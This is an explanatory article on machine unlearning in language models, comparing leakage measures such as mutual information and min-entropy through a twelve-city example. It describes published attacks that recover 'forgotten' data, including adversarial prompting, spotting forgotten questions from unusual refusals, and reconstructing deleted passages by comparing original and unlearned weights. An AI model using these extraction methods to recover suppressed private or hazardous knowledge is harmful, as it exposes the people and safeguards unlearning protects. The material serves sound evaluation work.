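# Which information-theoretic leakage measures fit claims that a model has forgotten something

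## What a claim of forgetting says

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, called the forget set. The forget set might be one person's records, a copyrighted novel or a collection of texts on dangerous pathogens. When a developer says that a language model has "forgotten" something, the claim is usually based on such a procedure and on later tests in which the model no longer gave the old answers.

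Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, give safety, privacy and copyright as the usual reasons for wanting a model to forget something. Under Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as Ren, Xing and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2025), people can have their personal data deleted when a company no longer needs it, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that they have since withdrawn. How the law treats a trained model is a harder question. The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board when an AI model counts as anonymous, and the Board responded in an opinion (EDPB, 2024). Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court later overturned the fine, according to the survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. Several newspapers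 have sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement over the use of their articles, and *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) lists takedown duties among the reasons for unlearning research. For safety, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives the example of hazardous biological knowledge that a developer might want to remove.

What forgetting requires depends on the reason for it. Ren and colleagues point out that data protection law may require strong guarantees that the information has left the model, whereas a developer who filters harmful knowledge may need only a model that never outputs it. Much of the problem with the word "forgotten" is that it covers both cases.

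### Retraining and its cheaper substitutes

The exact way to make a model forget is to retrain it from scratch without the forget set. The retrained model is the usual reference for real forgetting, though Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) dispute its value as a reference in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so Xu and colleagues state the criterion for exact unlearning in terms of distributions. The unlearning procedure must produce any given set of weights with the same probability as retraining would. Agreement with a retrained model on a finite list of test prompts does not meet this criterion.

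*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large models. Even SISA training, in which the developer splits the training data into parts and saves intermediate checkpoints so that only the affected portion needs retraining, has too much overhead.

Developers therefore settle for approximate unlearning. They take the trained model and fine-tune it for a short while, hoping to land close to where retraining would have ended. Four methods come up again and again:

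- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, changing the weights so that the recorded answers become less probable.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats those answers as examples of what not to produce and lowers their probability relative to the original model, with a push that weakens as the probability falls.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's internal activations, which it pushes towards a random direction at one layer when the input comes from the forget set.
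- Entropy maximisation, which Yuan and colleagues proposed, pulls the model's probabilities for each next token (a word or fragment of a word) towards an even spread over the whole vocabulary.

A model with random, untrained weights has no information about the forget set, so entropy maximisation treats its even spread of probability as a well-defined target. Another common approach is to train the model to decline to answer. In the version that Yuan and colleagues describe, the developer fine-tunes the model on forget-set questions, each paired with one of 100 stock refusals such as "I don't know".

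All of these objectives act on the model's outputs or activations. None contains a term for what somebody could infer from them, and attacks can still extract the targeted information. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) used adversarial prompts to test models produced by several fine-tuning methods that had scored above 0.91 on a standard measure of forgetting. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of the replies leaked targeted information, against 87.5% for the model before any unlearning. The study counted every reply with a leakage score above 0.2, so the figures probably include partial leaks, but they are still close to the rate for the untreated model. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in a controlled Microsoft Research study, where changed questions and strategic prompts gave different results from the standard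 tests.

### The attacker's problem

A more exact claim must specify an attacker and what the attacker wants. The terms for this come from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures how much a system's visible behaviour reveals about hidden data. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who does not know the secret but assigns a probability to each value it might have. These probabilities are the prior. The attacker then makes an observation, which for a language model means everything the attacker gets from it, whether sampled text, output probabilities, internal activations or the weights. The updated probabilities are the posterior. Leakage is how much the attacker's position improves from prior to posterior, according to the chosen measure.

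The running example comes from *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026). Kaleem invented 156 people and assigned each a birth city from a list of twelve, including Paris, Cairo, Lisbon and Oslo, with the people spread evenly over the cities. He taught two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the birth cities of 108 people, then applied unlearning methods to 48 of those 108. For each of the 48, the secret is the person's birth city, which outside sources can't reveal because the person is fictional. The prior is 1/12 for each city, so a blind guess succeeds 8.3% of the time.

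Suppose now that unlearning has left a trace. Asked where the person was born, the model names the true city with probability 0.34 and each of the eleven others with probability 0.06. The attacker asks once and gets "Lisbon". Using Bayes' rule, the attacker multiplies each city's prior by the chance of that reply if the city were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Lisbon gets 1/12 × 0.34 and every other city gets 1/12 × 0.06. After rescaling, the posterior is 0.34 for Lisbon and 0.06 for each of the rest. The reply has raised the attacker's chance of guessing correctly from one in twelve to about one in three.

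This calculation assumes that the attacker knows the figures 0.34 and 0.06. Alvim and colleagues note that the field typically assumes this kind of knowledge, with the attacker knowing how the system works and lacking only the secret. The assumption is cautious, but it is plausible for published unlearning methods, since anyone can run the method on facts they choose and see what it does.

### Four measures

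Most of the measures are in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A choice among eight equally likely cities has three bits of uncertainty, because three yes/no questions that each halve the options will identify the city. A choice among twelve equally likely cities has log₂ 12, or about 3.58, bits.

- Shannon entropy is the average number of bits of uncertainty in a distribution, −Σ p log₂ p, and for the twelve cities it is 3.58 bits.
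- Mutual information is the average fall in the secret's Shannon entropy once the attacker has the observation, so here it can lie anywhere from 0 to 3.58 bits.
- Min-entropy is minus the base-2 logarithm of the chance that the single best guess is right, −log₂(1/12), which is again 3.58 bits.
- Guessing entropy is the expected number of guesses when the attacker tries candidates from most to least likely, (1 + 2 + … + 12)/12, or 6.5 guesses.

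Unlike the other three, mutual information describes a change. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) defines leakage as initial uncertainty minus remaining uncertainty. With Shannon entropy as the measure of uncertainty, this difference is the mutual information. In the Lisbon case, the attacker starts with 3.585 bits of uncertainty and has 3.208 left after one reply, so the reply has leaked 0.377 bits.

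Shannon entropy and min-entropy agree at 3.58 bits because the prior is even. When all n candidates are equally likely, both equal log₂ n, and guessing entropy is (n + 1)/2, so any one of the three determines the others. With an uneven distribution, one figure no longer determines the others. If an attacker gives Paris a probability of one half and splits the rest evenly over the other eleven cities, Shannon entropy is 2.73 bits, min-entropy is 1 bit and guessing entropy is 4 guesses. The posterior after an observation is usually uneven, so a developer who reports "bits of uncertainty" for an unlearned model has to name the entropy measure.

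### Whose uncertainty?

The posterior is easy to mistake for the model's output distribution, which is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens or answers. The posterior belongs to the attacker, who may derive it from the output distribution by any rule, including rules that no ordinary user would think of.

In the Lisbon example, the two distributions contain the same numbers, 0.34 once and 0.06 eleven times, only because the prior is even, the attacker sees a single reply, and the wrong answers are spread evenly. If the attacker can read the model's probabilities directly, the two distributions differ. The attacker sees one city at 0.34 and the rest at 0.06, and an attacker who knows that the true city has the highest probability has no uncertainty left. The entropy of the output distribution is still 3.21 bits, not far below the maximum.

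The table shows the same calculation for five imaginary models. All figures are Shannon entropies in bits. The attacker knows how each model behaves but does not know the city at first.

| How the model answers | Output distribution | Attacker, after one reply | Attacker, after reading all probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true city, always | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", always | 0 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
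| The true city 34% of the time, each other city 6% | 3.21 | 3.21 | 0 |
| Never the true city, the other eleven evenly | 3.46 | 3.46 | 0 |
| All twelve cities evenly | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.58 |

The models in the top two rows both have zero output entropy, because each puts all its probability on a single reply, yet one reveals the secret completely and the other reveals nothing about it. Alvim and colleagues cite a general result that explains the difference. A system leaks nothing exactly when its outputs have the same probabilities whatever the secret is. How spread out those probabilities are does not matter.

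The word "always" in the second row matters because a model that answers "I don't know" only about the people it was supposed to forget reveals who those people are. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) treats hiding who was forgotten as a separate security property from suppressing the answer. Unlike the imaginary refusal, a real one also leaves each city with some small probability, and an attacker who can see how those probabilities rank learns more than the text alone reveals. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, tested this on a model that answers questions about pictures and text. They steered the model's internal activations so that it declined to answer, then asked it the forgotten questions as multiple choice with no option to refuse. It picked the right answer 45.83% of the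 time, where chance was 25%.

The model in the fourth row reveals the secret by never naming the true city. An attacker who can read the probabilities needs only to pick the lowest, and one limited to sampled replies can keep asking until the other eleven cities have all appeared, which takes about 33 replies on average. Yet the model looks successful on any test that counts correct answers, and its output is nearly as spread out as it could be. Chen and colleagues make the same point about real models, where a "least-likely rule" could recover an answer that training has pushed to the bottom of the ranking. They tested their own unlearning method against four similar rules, which always take the model's first, second, third or fourth choice. The best rule was right 30.0% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 25% expected from blind guessing.

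Other methods push the probability of the true answer far down. In Kaleem's experiment, a GPT-2 that had never learned the facts typically gave a person's true city a probability of about 1 in 8,000. After NPO, the typical probability was below 1 in 100 trillion. Some of that drop is general damage to the model, since NPO also lowered the probability of the cities of people no model had learned about, but the extra drop for the forgotten people was still a factor of roughly 3,000 or more. The probability of the forgotten answer therefore distinguishes the model from one that never learned the fact, though it doesn't prove that the true city ranked last of the twelve.

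The last row is the ideal behind entropy maximisation. In theory it is safe, but only if the spread is equally even whichever city is the true one and the attacker sees nothing but the output. Either condition can fail when a developer flattens the output, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* argues that a model's hidden layers can keep information that no longer reaches its output. *Leak@k* (2025) describes an unlearning method, a variant of NPO, that instead lowers output entropy by making the model's answers more deterministic. A developer could thus report either a rise or a fall in output entropy as progress, and neither would show how many of the twelve cities an attacker still has to consider.

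## Stating the secret, the attacker's view and the baseline

None of the four measures has a value until the developer specifies what the secret is, what the attacker can see, and how well the attacker would do without help from the forgotten data. Two developers who specify these differently can report quite different leakage for the same model.

### Four secrets

The word "forgotten" can refer to at least four secrets, and some are harder to guess than others before the attacker has seen anything. The table applies them to Kaleem's invented people. It assumes the attacker has the list of all 156 names and knows how many people the model learned and how many the developer then removed.

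| Secret | In the twelve-city example | How often a blind guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a known question | One forgotten person's birth city | 8.3% |
| The exact wording of a text | The sentence that taught the model that city | Depends on how predictable the wording is |
| Membership: whether a record was in the training data | Whether a person on the list was among the 108 the model learned | 69.2%, by always saying yes |
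| Which item the developer deleted | Whether one of those 108 people was among the 48 removed | 55.6%, by always saying no |

How much an attacker's accuracy tells us depends on how often they could guess correctly without the model. An attacker who names people's birth cities correctly 60% of the time has learned a great deal, because always guessing the most common city would usually be wrong. If the secret is whether a record was in the training set, and more than 60% of the candidate records were, the same accuracy is worse than always answering yes.

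A developer can protect one of these secrets and expose another. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* tested this with an attacker who sees only generated text and has prompts (questions put to the model) that the developer did not delete. Earlier attacks typically started from a known question and tried to recover its answer, but this attacker has to find the question. The attacker asks about many names, notes where the model declines to answer unusually often, and concentrates on the most suspicious names. When there was a single target, the attack identified the forgotten name, or pair of names, in every run across three unlearning methods, three language models and three benchmarks.

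The contrast was sharpest for NPO on PISTOL, a benchmark built on relations between pairs of names. The model's replies to the forgotten questions shared no words with the true answers, so a test for the old answers would give it a perfect score. The attack still reconstructed 96.1% of those questions. However, only 58.5% of the questions it proposed were real, and a reconstruction counted if another language model judged it to be on the same topic. Even so, the question alone can do harm, as when a clinical assistant has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment and its odd refusal when someone asks about it reveals the link.

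Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) point out in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* that a successful deletion request is also evidence of membership, meaning that the data had been in the training set. They scored eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Four methods, including RMU, passed on forgetting but failed on leakage, which they measured by how easily an attacker could tell replies about deleted data from ordinary replies.

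### What the attacker can see

The attacker may see sampled text, output probabilities, or the weights, from which they can compute the internal activations. The weights also let them compute the probabilities, and the probabilities let them sample text, so an attacker with more access can always do at least as well. A limit on leakage from the weights therefore also applies to sampled text, but a limit for sampled text guarantees nothing once the developer shows users the probabilities or publishes the weights.

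Some attackers also hold two versions of the model, from before and after unlearning. The second version adds to whichever view the attacker already has, so the strongest attacker has both sets of weights. The attack in *TRACE* (2026) compares the two versions to reconstruct deleted sentences without knowing any part of them in advance. In a test on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, it recovered 51.25% of the sentences exactly after NPO when it had both sets of weights. With black-box access, where the attacker can query the models but not look inside, it recovered 27.5%. When the developer had retrained instead of using NPO, the figure fell to 5%.

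Researchers disagree about whether attackers can realistically get the older version. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes that they can't, because compliance typically requires the developer to take the original model offline as soon as the new one replaces it. This seems right for a hosted model and an attacker who arrives after the replacement. It doesn't hold for open weights, which people will already have downloaded, or for an attacker who saved the model's output probabilities before the deletion. *TRACE* notes that providers also often keep old versions for audits and rollbacks. The developer usually knows whether the weights were ever public and who can access the old copies, and the claim should state both.

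### Why two versions defeat exact retraining

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a published sum to explain how a perfect deletion can still reveal the deleted data. Suppose the sum is 1,240 before Alice withdraws her number and 1,203 afterwards. The deletion is perfect because the second sum is exactly what the publisher would have released if Alice had never taken part. But anyone who sees both sums can subtract one from the other and learn that her number was 37.

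*Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) turned this comparison into an attack on language models. The NeurIPS conference version, *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, limits the claim to settings where attackers can read both models' probabilities, as they can with open weights.

The attack treats the original model as a retrained model that has had some further training on the forget set. Write p for the probability the original model gives to a possible next token, r for the retrained model's probability, and q for the probability in the forgotten text itself. Further training moves the model part of the way from r towards q, so the attacker can estimate q by continuing in the same direction beyond p:

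log q = log r + w (log p − log r)

The number w is larger than 1 when the original model had only partly learned the forget set. Wu and colleagues used 2.0 for one model and 1.4 for another.

The twelve-city example shows why this works. Suppose the original model gives Paris 0.30, Lisbon 0.20 and each other city 0.05, while the retrained model gives Paris 0.32, Lisbon 0.05 and each other city 0.063. Paris is the top answer in both models for reasons unrelated to the forgotten record. With w = 2, each city's score is p²/r, and after rescaling Lisbon has 0.54 and Paris 0.19. Lisbon scores highest because it is the only city that lost much probability when the record was removed.

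Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on three benchmarks, then fine-tuned fresh copies without the 10% of the data to be forgotten. The third benchmark, WMDP, covers hazardous knowledge. The attacker knew the first half of each forgotten passage and had to produce the second half. The table gives the share of passages recovered exactly.

| Benchmark and model | Retrained model only | Original model only | Both models |
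|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP, Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Much of an attacker's success with both models comes from the original model, which no later deletion can recall. But releasing the unlearned model does help someone who kept the original learn more about the forgotten passages. This added harm is the rise from the third column to the fourth, between 2.5 and 12.3 percentage points. Two commercial releases would probably also differ in many other ways, which should make the comparison noisier than it was here.

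Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, put this kind of gain into bits, though for a different secret. Their attacker wants to know which of a set of records are in the retained data, which nobody asked to delete. Let M stand for the membership of those records, s₀ for what the attacker observes from the original model, and s₁ for what the attacker observes from the unlearned one. The "privacy knowledge gain" is the mutual information with both views minus the mutual information with one:

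Gain = I(M; s₀, s₁) − I(M; s)

Here s is whichever single view the attacker would otherwise have. If s is the original model, s₀, then by the chain rule for mutual information the gain equals I(M; s₁ | s₀), the information about M that the unlearned model, s₁, adds for someone who has already studied the original. This quantity can't be negative, so a second view never reduces the attacker's information about M.

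Xue and colleagues state that the gain is positive exactly when unlearning changes the model's behaviour differently on members and non-members. In their image classifiers, predictions changed less on images the model had trained on than on images it had never seen. But such a difference does not guarantee a gain in general. If an attacker could already identify every member from the original model, the unlearned model would add no information, even if its behaviour had changed differently on the two groups.

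Cohen and colleagues show that deleting some people's records can put other people's data at severe risk. They describe a task that an algorithm can perform once with strong privacy protection. But if the curator retrains perfectly after every deletion, an attacker who controls a small number of records can delete them one by one and reconstruct almost the whole dataset. A claim of forgetting should therefore also state whose secret it covers.

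### What belongs to the baseline

The baseline is the attacker's success without help from the forgotten data, but with whatever the attacker could work out from the retained data. Suppose the retained data include an article about a person's childhood football club in Lisbon, and an attacker with only those data would name the right birth city 60% of the time. If an attacker who questions the unlearned model is also right 60% of the time, the forgotten record has leaked nothing. The same result would look like a serious leak if the baseline were set at one in twelve.

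Even Kaleem's invented people need a check of this kind. The 156 people are split evenly among twelve cities, thirteen to each, and the model can still give the cities of the 60 people who were not selected for forgetting. If all thirteen people from Cairo were among those 60, an attacker who knew about the even split could rule out Cairo for everyone else. The prior stays at 1/12 for each city only if the 60 retained people are also split evenly, or if the attacker doesn't know how Kaleem assigned the cities.

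In real text, the prior is harder to separate from leakage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch and collected training sequences that the models could complete word for word, typically with a 25-token prompt and a 25-token continuation. They then deleted those sequences from the training data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of them. When stricter filters also removed passages that only partly overlapped with the sequences, the new models completed about 1%.

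Some of the surviving sequences had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data or shared short fragments with other documents. For these, the developer drew the forget set too narrowly, so a retrained model would give too generous a baseline. Other sequences were predictable, such as a run of numbers, and the prior accounts for their completion. In either case, a word-for-word completion doesn't prove that the exact text was in the training data, so a text's wording and its membership are separate secrets too.

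The usual way to find the baseline is to train a model without the forget set and attack it in the same way. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes the ideal reference as the whole distribution of models that retraining could produce, so one retrained model is only a sample. The baseline success rate on the forgotten questions may also be above zero. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), a model that had never seen TOFU's forget set still gave some correct answers, perhaps because the retained examples resemble the forgotten ones.

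### Indistinguishable from a retrained model

The argument for the retrained model as reference is that the forgotten records can't have influenced a model that never trained on them. If nobody can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one, nothing in it points to the forgotten records beyond what retraining would leave. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All*, make this precise with a game borrowed from cryptography:

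1. The attacker chooses the training data and receives the original model, together with the training and unlearning procedures.
2. The attacker chooses which records to forget.
3. A challenger makes one model by unlearning and another by retraining, then hands over both in random order. In the black-box version, the attacker may only query them.
4. The attacker guesses which is which.

An unlearning method achieves "computational unlearning" if no attacker with realistic computing power can win noticeably more than half the time. Brimhall and colleagues tested four published methods on image classifiers, and their attacker won more than 60% of the time for every forget set size. When the forget set was a whole class of images, the attacker always won. Several methods were detectable because they over-suppressed, pushing the usual membership test score below that of a retrained model.

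When training involves chance, the game also rules out every deterministic unlearning method. The attacker can run the method on the original model and see which of the two candidates matches the result.

This test is demanding, but it measures something narrower than the leakage of a person's data. The attacker chose the forget set and already knows its contents. The secret is the order of the two models, which is a single random bit. Retraining passes the test by definition, yet the attack by Wu and colleagues works against retrained models. Conversely, an attacker who wins every round proves that unlearning left a trace, but not that anyone could recover a person's birth city from it.

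### Two claims, two references

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue that the retrained model is the wrong target. One of their examples is an image generator that was trained on openly licensed pictures but still produces recognisable images of SpongeBob. If a model can infringe copyright or reveal private facts without having trained on the offending data, there is no such data to leave out when retraining, yet the person harmed still has a complaint.

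They also compared an image classifier with its retrained version. Accuracy on the forgotten images fell from 84% to 33%. But when each model gave a set of plausible labels instead of one, the set missed the true label 6% of the time before retraining and 8% after. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a less certain model can keep the true label in its set by making the set larger. Measuring how much an attacker gained would also require the size of the sets.

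Alkhatib and colleagues want to replace the retrained model with a statistical guarantee about outputs, such as a probability of at most 1% that a system emits a user's private information. They concede that this guarantee may not meet a legal duty to stop using someone's records, because data protection law is mainly about how companies process data. They would leave that problem to separate work on what attackers can reconstruct from the weights.

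Much of this dispute goes away once the two sides separate removing data from suppressing outputs. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a GDPR deletion request might have nothing to do with outputs. A developer who claims that no trace of the data remains should compare the unlearned model with models retrained without it. A developer who claims that the model can't supply something, such as instructions for making a pathogen, should compare the attacker's success with a fixed ceiling, wherever the knowledge came from. The SpongeBob generator could satisfy the first claim and fail the second.

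The system that Tiwary and colleagues built has the opposite problem. It drafts each reply with the original model and discards any draft to which the original assigns a much higher probability than the unlearned model does. On their leakage test, replies about deleted data looked as ordinary as those of a retrained model. But the system still uses the original weights, which contain everything that was learned from the deleted records, so a claim of "no trace of this data" would be false.

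Limiting what a model emits may also fail to limit what an attacker can infer. The imaginary model that never names the true city would meet any ceiling on emitting it, but an attacker could identify the city by its absence. For a claim that the secret "cannot be obtained" to hold, the ceiling has to apply to the probability that the attacker's best guess is correct after the observation.

### A form for the twelve-city claim

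A developer who wants to claim that Kaleem's model has forgotten a birth city could fill in the form like this.

| What to state | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No trace of this data |
| Secret | The birth city of one of the 48 forgotten people |
| What the attacker already knows | The person's name, the twelve possible cities and how the unlearning method behaves |
| Prior | 1/12 for each city, provided that the retained people's cities give no hint |
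| View | Sampled replies from the unlearned model; no probabilities, weights or earlier version |
| Reference | Models trained the same way without the 48 people |
| Baseline | 8.3% for a single guess |
| Budgets | The number of replies the attacker may draw (k) and of cities the attacker may name (m) |
| Secrets outside the claim | The exact training text, who was in the training data, and whom the developer deleted |

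Because the people are fictional, the claim "this cannot be obtained here" could also use 8.3% as its ceiling. For the person with the football club in Lisbon, the two claims would need different figures. "This cannot be obtained here" would use whatever lower ceiling the developer is prepared to promise, while the other claim would use the 60% from the retained data.

The attacker's view affects the result most. If the attacker also has the original model, which learned the cities, they may be able to get the answer just by asking it, and no unlearning method can change that. The developer can then report only how much releasing the unlearned model adds to what the original already reveals.

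## What Shannon entropy and mutual information show

The form for the twelve-city claim includes the secret, the attacker's view and the baseline, but not yet a measure of the leakage. Mutual information is the usual candidate. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, described it as the emerging consensus among researchers on information flow, but argued that it is a poor guide to whether an attacker can guess a secret.

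Write X for the secret and Y for the observation. The three formulas are:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) H(X|Y = y)

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X|Y = y) is the entropy of the posterior after the attacker observes y, and H(X|Y) is the average of that entropy over all possible observations, weighted by their probability. Mutual information is therefore an average over both secrets and observations.

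This average measures how much the observation helps one kind of attacker. Suppose the attacker states a probability for each of the twelve cities and receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (2014) proves that the observation reduces the average penalty by exactly I(X;Y). This result doesn't cover an attacker who instead tries to name the right city.

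The model from the Lisbon example, which names the true city 34% of the time and each other city 6% of the time, leaks 0.377 bits per reply. A model that names the true city 10.5% of the time and otherwise replies "I don't know" leaks the same amount, because about one reply in ten reveals all 3.58 bits. With one reply and one guess, an attacker is right 34% of the time against the Lisbon model but only 18% of the time against the refusing one. However, the refusing model never names a wrong city, so the attacker knows that any city it names is correct.

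All of these figures also depend on the prior. Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi point out in *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow* that an attacker's assumed probabilities may be wrong, for instance because their information is out of date. The usual calculation assumes that the attacker's prior is correct.

### Smith's two programs

Smith's example shows a much wider gap between leakage and guessing. The secret is an 8k-bit integer, with every value equally likely. One program prints the secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The other always prints the last k + 1 bits of the secret. The table gives the results for k = 8, a 64-bit secret.

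| | Prints the secret if divisible by 8 | Prints the last nine bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Remaining Shannon entropy | 55.83 bits | 55 bits |
| Chance that one guess is right | 1 in 8 | 1 in 36 quadrillion |

In general, the divisibility program leaks k + 0.169 bits and the last-bits program leaks k + 1. By this measure the last-bits program is slightly worse, although it leaves the attacker almost no chance of guessing the secret. The divisibility program leaks all 64 bits one time in eight and only 0.19 bits the rest of the time, for an average of 8.17 bits.

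Smith concluded that remaining Shannon entropy is of little use for judging the threat of a single guess, and proposed min-entropy instead. Rescaling mutual information doesn't solve the problem. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) cites a proof that no constant multiple of mutual information is an upper bound on maximal leakage, a measure based on how much an observation can multiply the chance of a correct guess.

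### How averages hide people

An unlearning method that works on seven people in eight and fails completely on the eighth would resemble the divisibility program. A developer who reports the average over a forget set can easily miss such a failure.

Suppose the developer removes 100 records, each containing a 20-bit secret, which has about as many possible values as a six-digit code. The method succeeds on 99 records, but the attacker learns the full secret in the other one. The total leakage is 20 bits, so the mean is 0.2 bits per record, or 1% of the 20 bits each secret contains.

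The mean would also be 0.2 bits if the attacker could instead rule out about 13% of the possible codes for every person. The chance of guessing any one code would then rise from 1 in 1,048,576 to about 1 in 913,000, which would hardly matter to anyone, whereas in the original case one person has lost all their protection.

Reporting the largest leakage for any single record alongside the mean would expose this. It wouldn't help with the averaging over observations, because each record's figure is already an average over them. If a model prints a person's code in one reply out of 100 and refuses in the others, that record again leaks 0.2 bits per reply. An attacker who draws 300 independent replies has a 95% chance of seeing the code.

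### What a small value guarantees

Pinsker's inequality implies that when the mutual information between two variables is close to zero, knowing one can help only slightly in guessing the other. The inequality uses nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The argument compares the real attacker with an imaginary one whose observation has nothing to do with the secret. The imaginary attacker can't do better than the best guess from the prior, which is the baseline here. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two cases by at most √(I/2). "The guess is right" is one such event, so:

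success ≤ baseline + √(I/2)

*From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* proves more generally that the attacker's gain under any bounded cost function is at most a constant times the square root of the mutual information.

Because of the square root, even a small leakage allows a much larger gain. A leakage of 0.01 nats allows a gain of about 7 percentage points, which for the twelve cities would take the attacker from 8.3% to 15.4%. To keep the gain below 0.1 percentage points, the developer needs a limit of 0.000002 nats.

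Meeting such a strict limit is sufficient but not always necessary. The bound is nearly exact for a yes/no secret with even odds, such as membership when half the candidates are members, but it can be much stricter than necessary for a secret with many possible values. If a model prints a 20-bit code once in 1,000 replies and otherwise refuses, one reply raises the attacker's chance of guessing the code by 0.1 percentage points but leaks about 0.014 nats, some 7,000 times the limit.

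The bound also covers only the average over secrets. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) gives a version for one value of the secret, which replaces √(I/2) with √(I/(2p)), where p is the prior probability of that value. With twelve equally likely cities and 0.01 nats, this bound is 24 points. The model's replies about people born in Oslo could therefore differ from its replies in general by much more than the average difference.

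### Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality starts from the entropy that remains. Write e for the chance that the attacker's best guess is wrong, n for the number of candidates, and H₂(e) for the entropy of a yes/no event with probability e. Then:

H(X|Y) ≤ H₂(e) + e log₂(n − 1)

Since H₂(e) is never more than one bit, this gives the simpler form that Smith uses:

e ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂(n − 1)

Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on an attacker's error rate, so a developer can use it to show that an attacker must often fail. A weak bound doesn't show that an attacker will succeed, so it isn't evidence of a leak.

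For the Lisbon model, whose remaining entropy is 3.208 bits, the full inequality gives a ceiling on the success rate of exactly 34%, because the wrong answers are spread evenly. The simpler form gives 36%, and Pinsker's inequality gives 44%. Near zero leakage, the simpler form is the loosest of the three. For a model that leaks nothing, it allows a success rate of 25%, though the true rate is 8.3%. At 0.01 nats of leakage, the full inequality gives 12.5%, somewhat tighter than the 15.4% from Pinsker's inequality.

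For Smith's divisibility program, the simpler form gives an upper bound of 14.3% on the attacker's chance of success, and the true figure is 12.5%. For the last-bits program, the bound is 15.6%, although the true figure is practically zero. No formula based only on the remaining entropy could do much better, because the two programs leave nearly the same entropy and any bound has to be high enough to cover the divisibility program.

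*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) applies Fano's inequality to trained models. The attacker has a list of candidate records and must use the model to identify the one that was in the training data. With two candidates, this becomes a membership test. A limit on the mutual information between the record and the model then limits the attacker's advantage.

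### Unlearning methods that minimise mutual information

Some unlearning methods use mutual information as a quantity to push down during training. Xu and Strohmer add it to the training objective as a penalty:

(1 − λ) × (loss on the task) + λ × I(output; Z)

The number λ sets how much performance the developer will give up to reduce leakage. The choice of Z determines what the penalty protects. When the aim is to remove an attribute, Z is that attribute, such as a person's gender in a model that predicts income.

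When the goal is to delete records, Z is the result of a coin flip. On heads, the model receives an input from the retained data, and on tails, it receives one from a mixture of the retained data and the forget set. If the mutual information between the output and the coin is zero, nobody can tell from the output which source the input came from. Xu and Strohmer call this marginal unlearning, because it targets only what the forget set adds to the retained data. A developer can check it without a retrained model, which is an advantage.

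*Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to language models. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over a batch of texts. The observation is a single token drawn from these averages, together with its position, and the penalty is again the mutual information between the observation and the coin.

Both works limit how accurately an observer could identify the source. With a fair coin and I in bits:

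accuracy ≤ 1 − H₂⁻¹(1 − I)

Here H₂⁻¹ turns an entropy into the matching error rate between 0 and 1/2. The bound is Fano's inequality with two candidates. At 0.01 nats, or 0.0144 bits, the observer can be right at most 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That figure should be compared with the highest value it could take, because the mixture is partly retained data. If the forget set makes up a tenth of the mixture, the mutual information can't exceed 0.052 bits and the observer can't be right more than 55% of the time, even if the model has forgotten nothing. The limit in Forgetting-MarI also applies only to an observer who sees one token, and evidence can add up over the many tokens in a whole reply.

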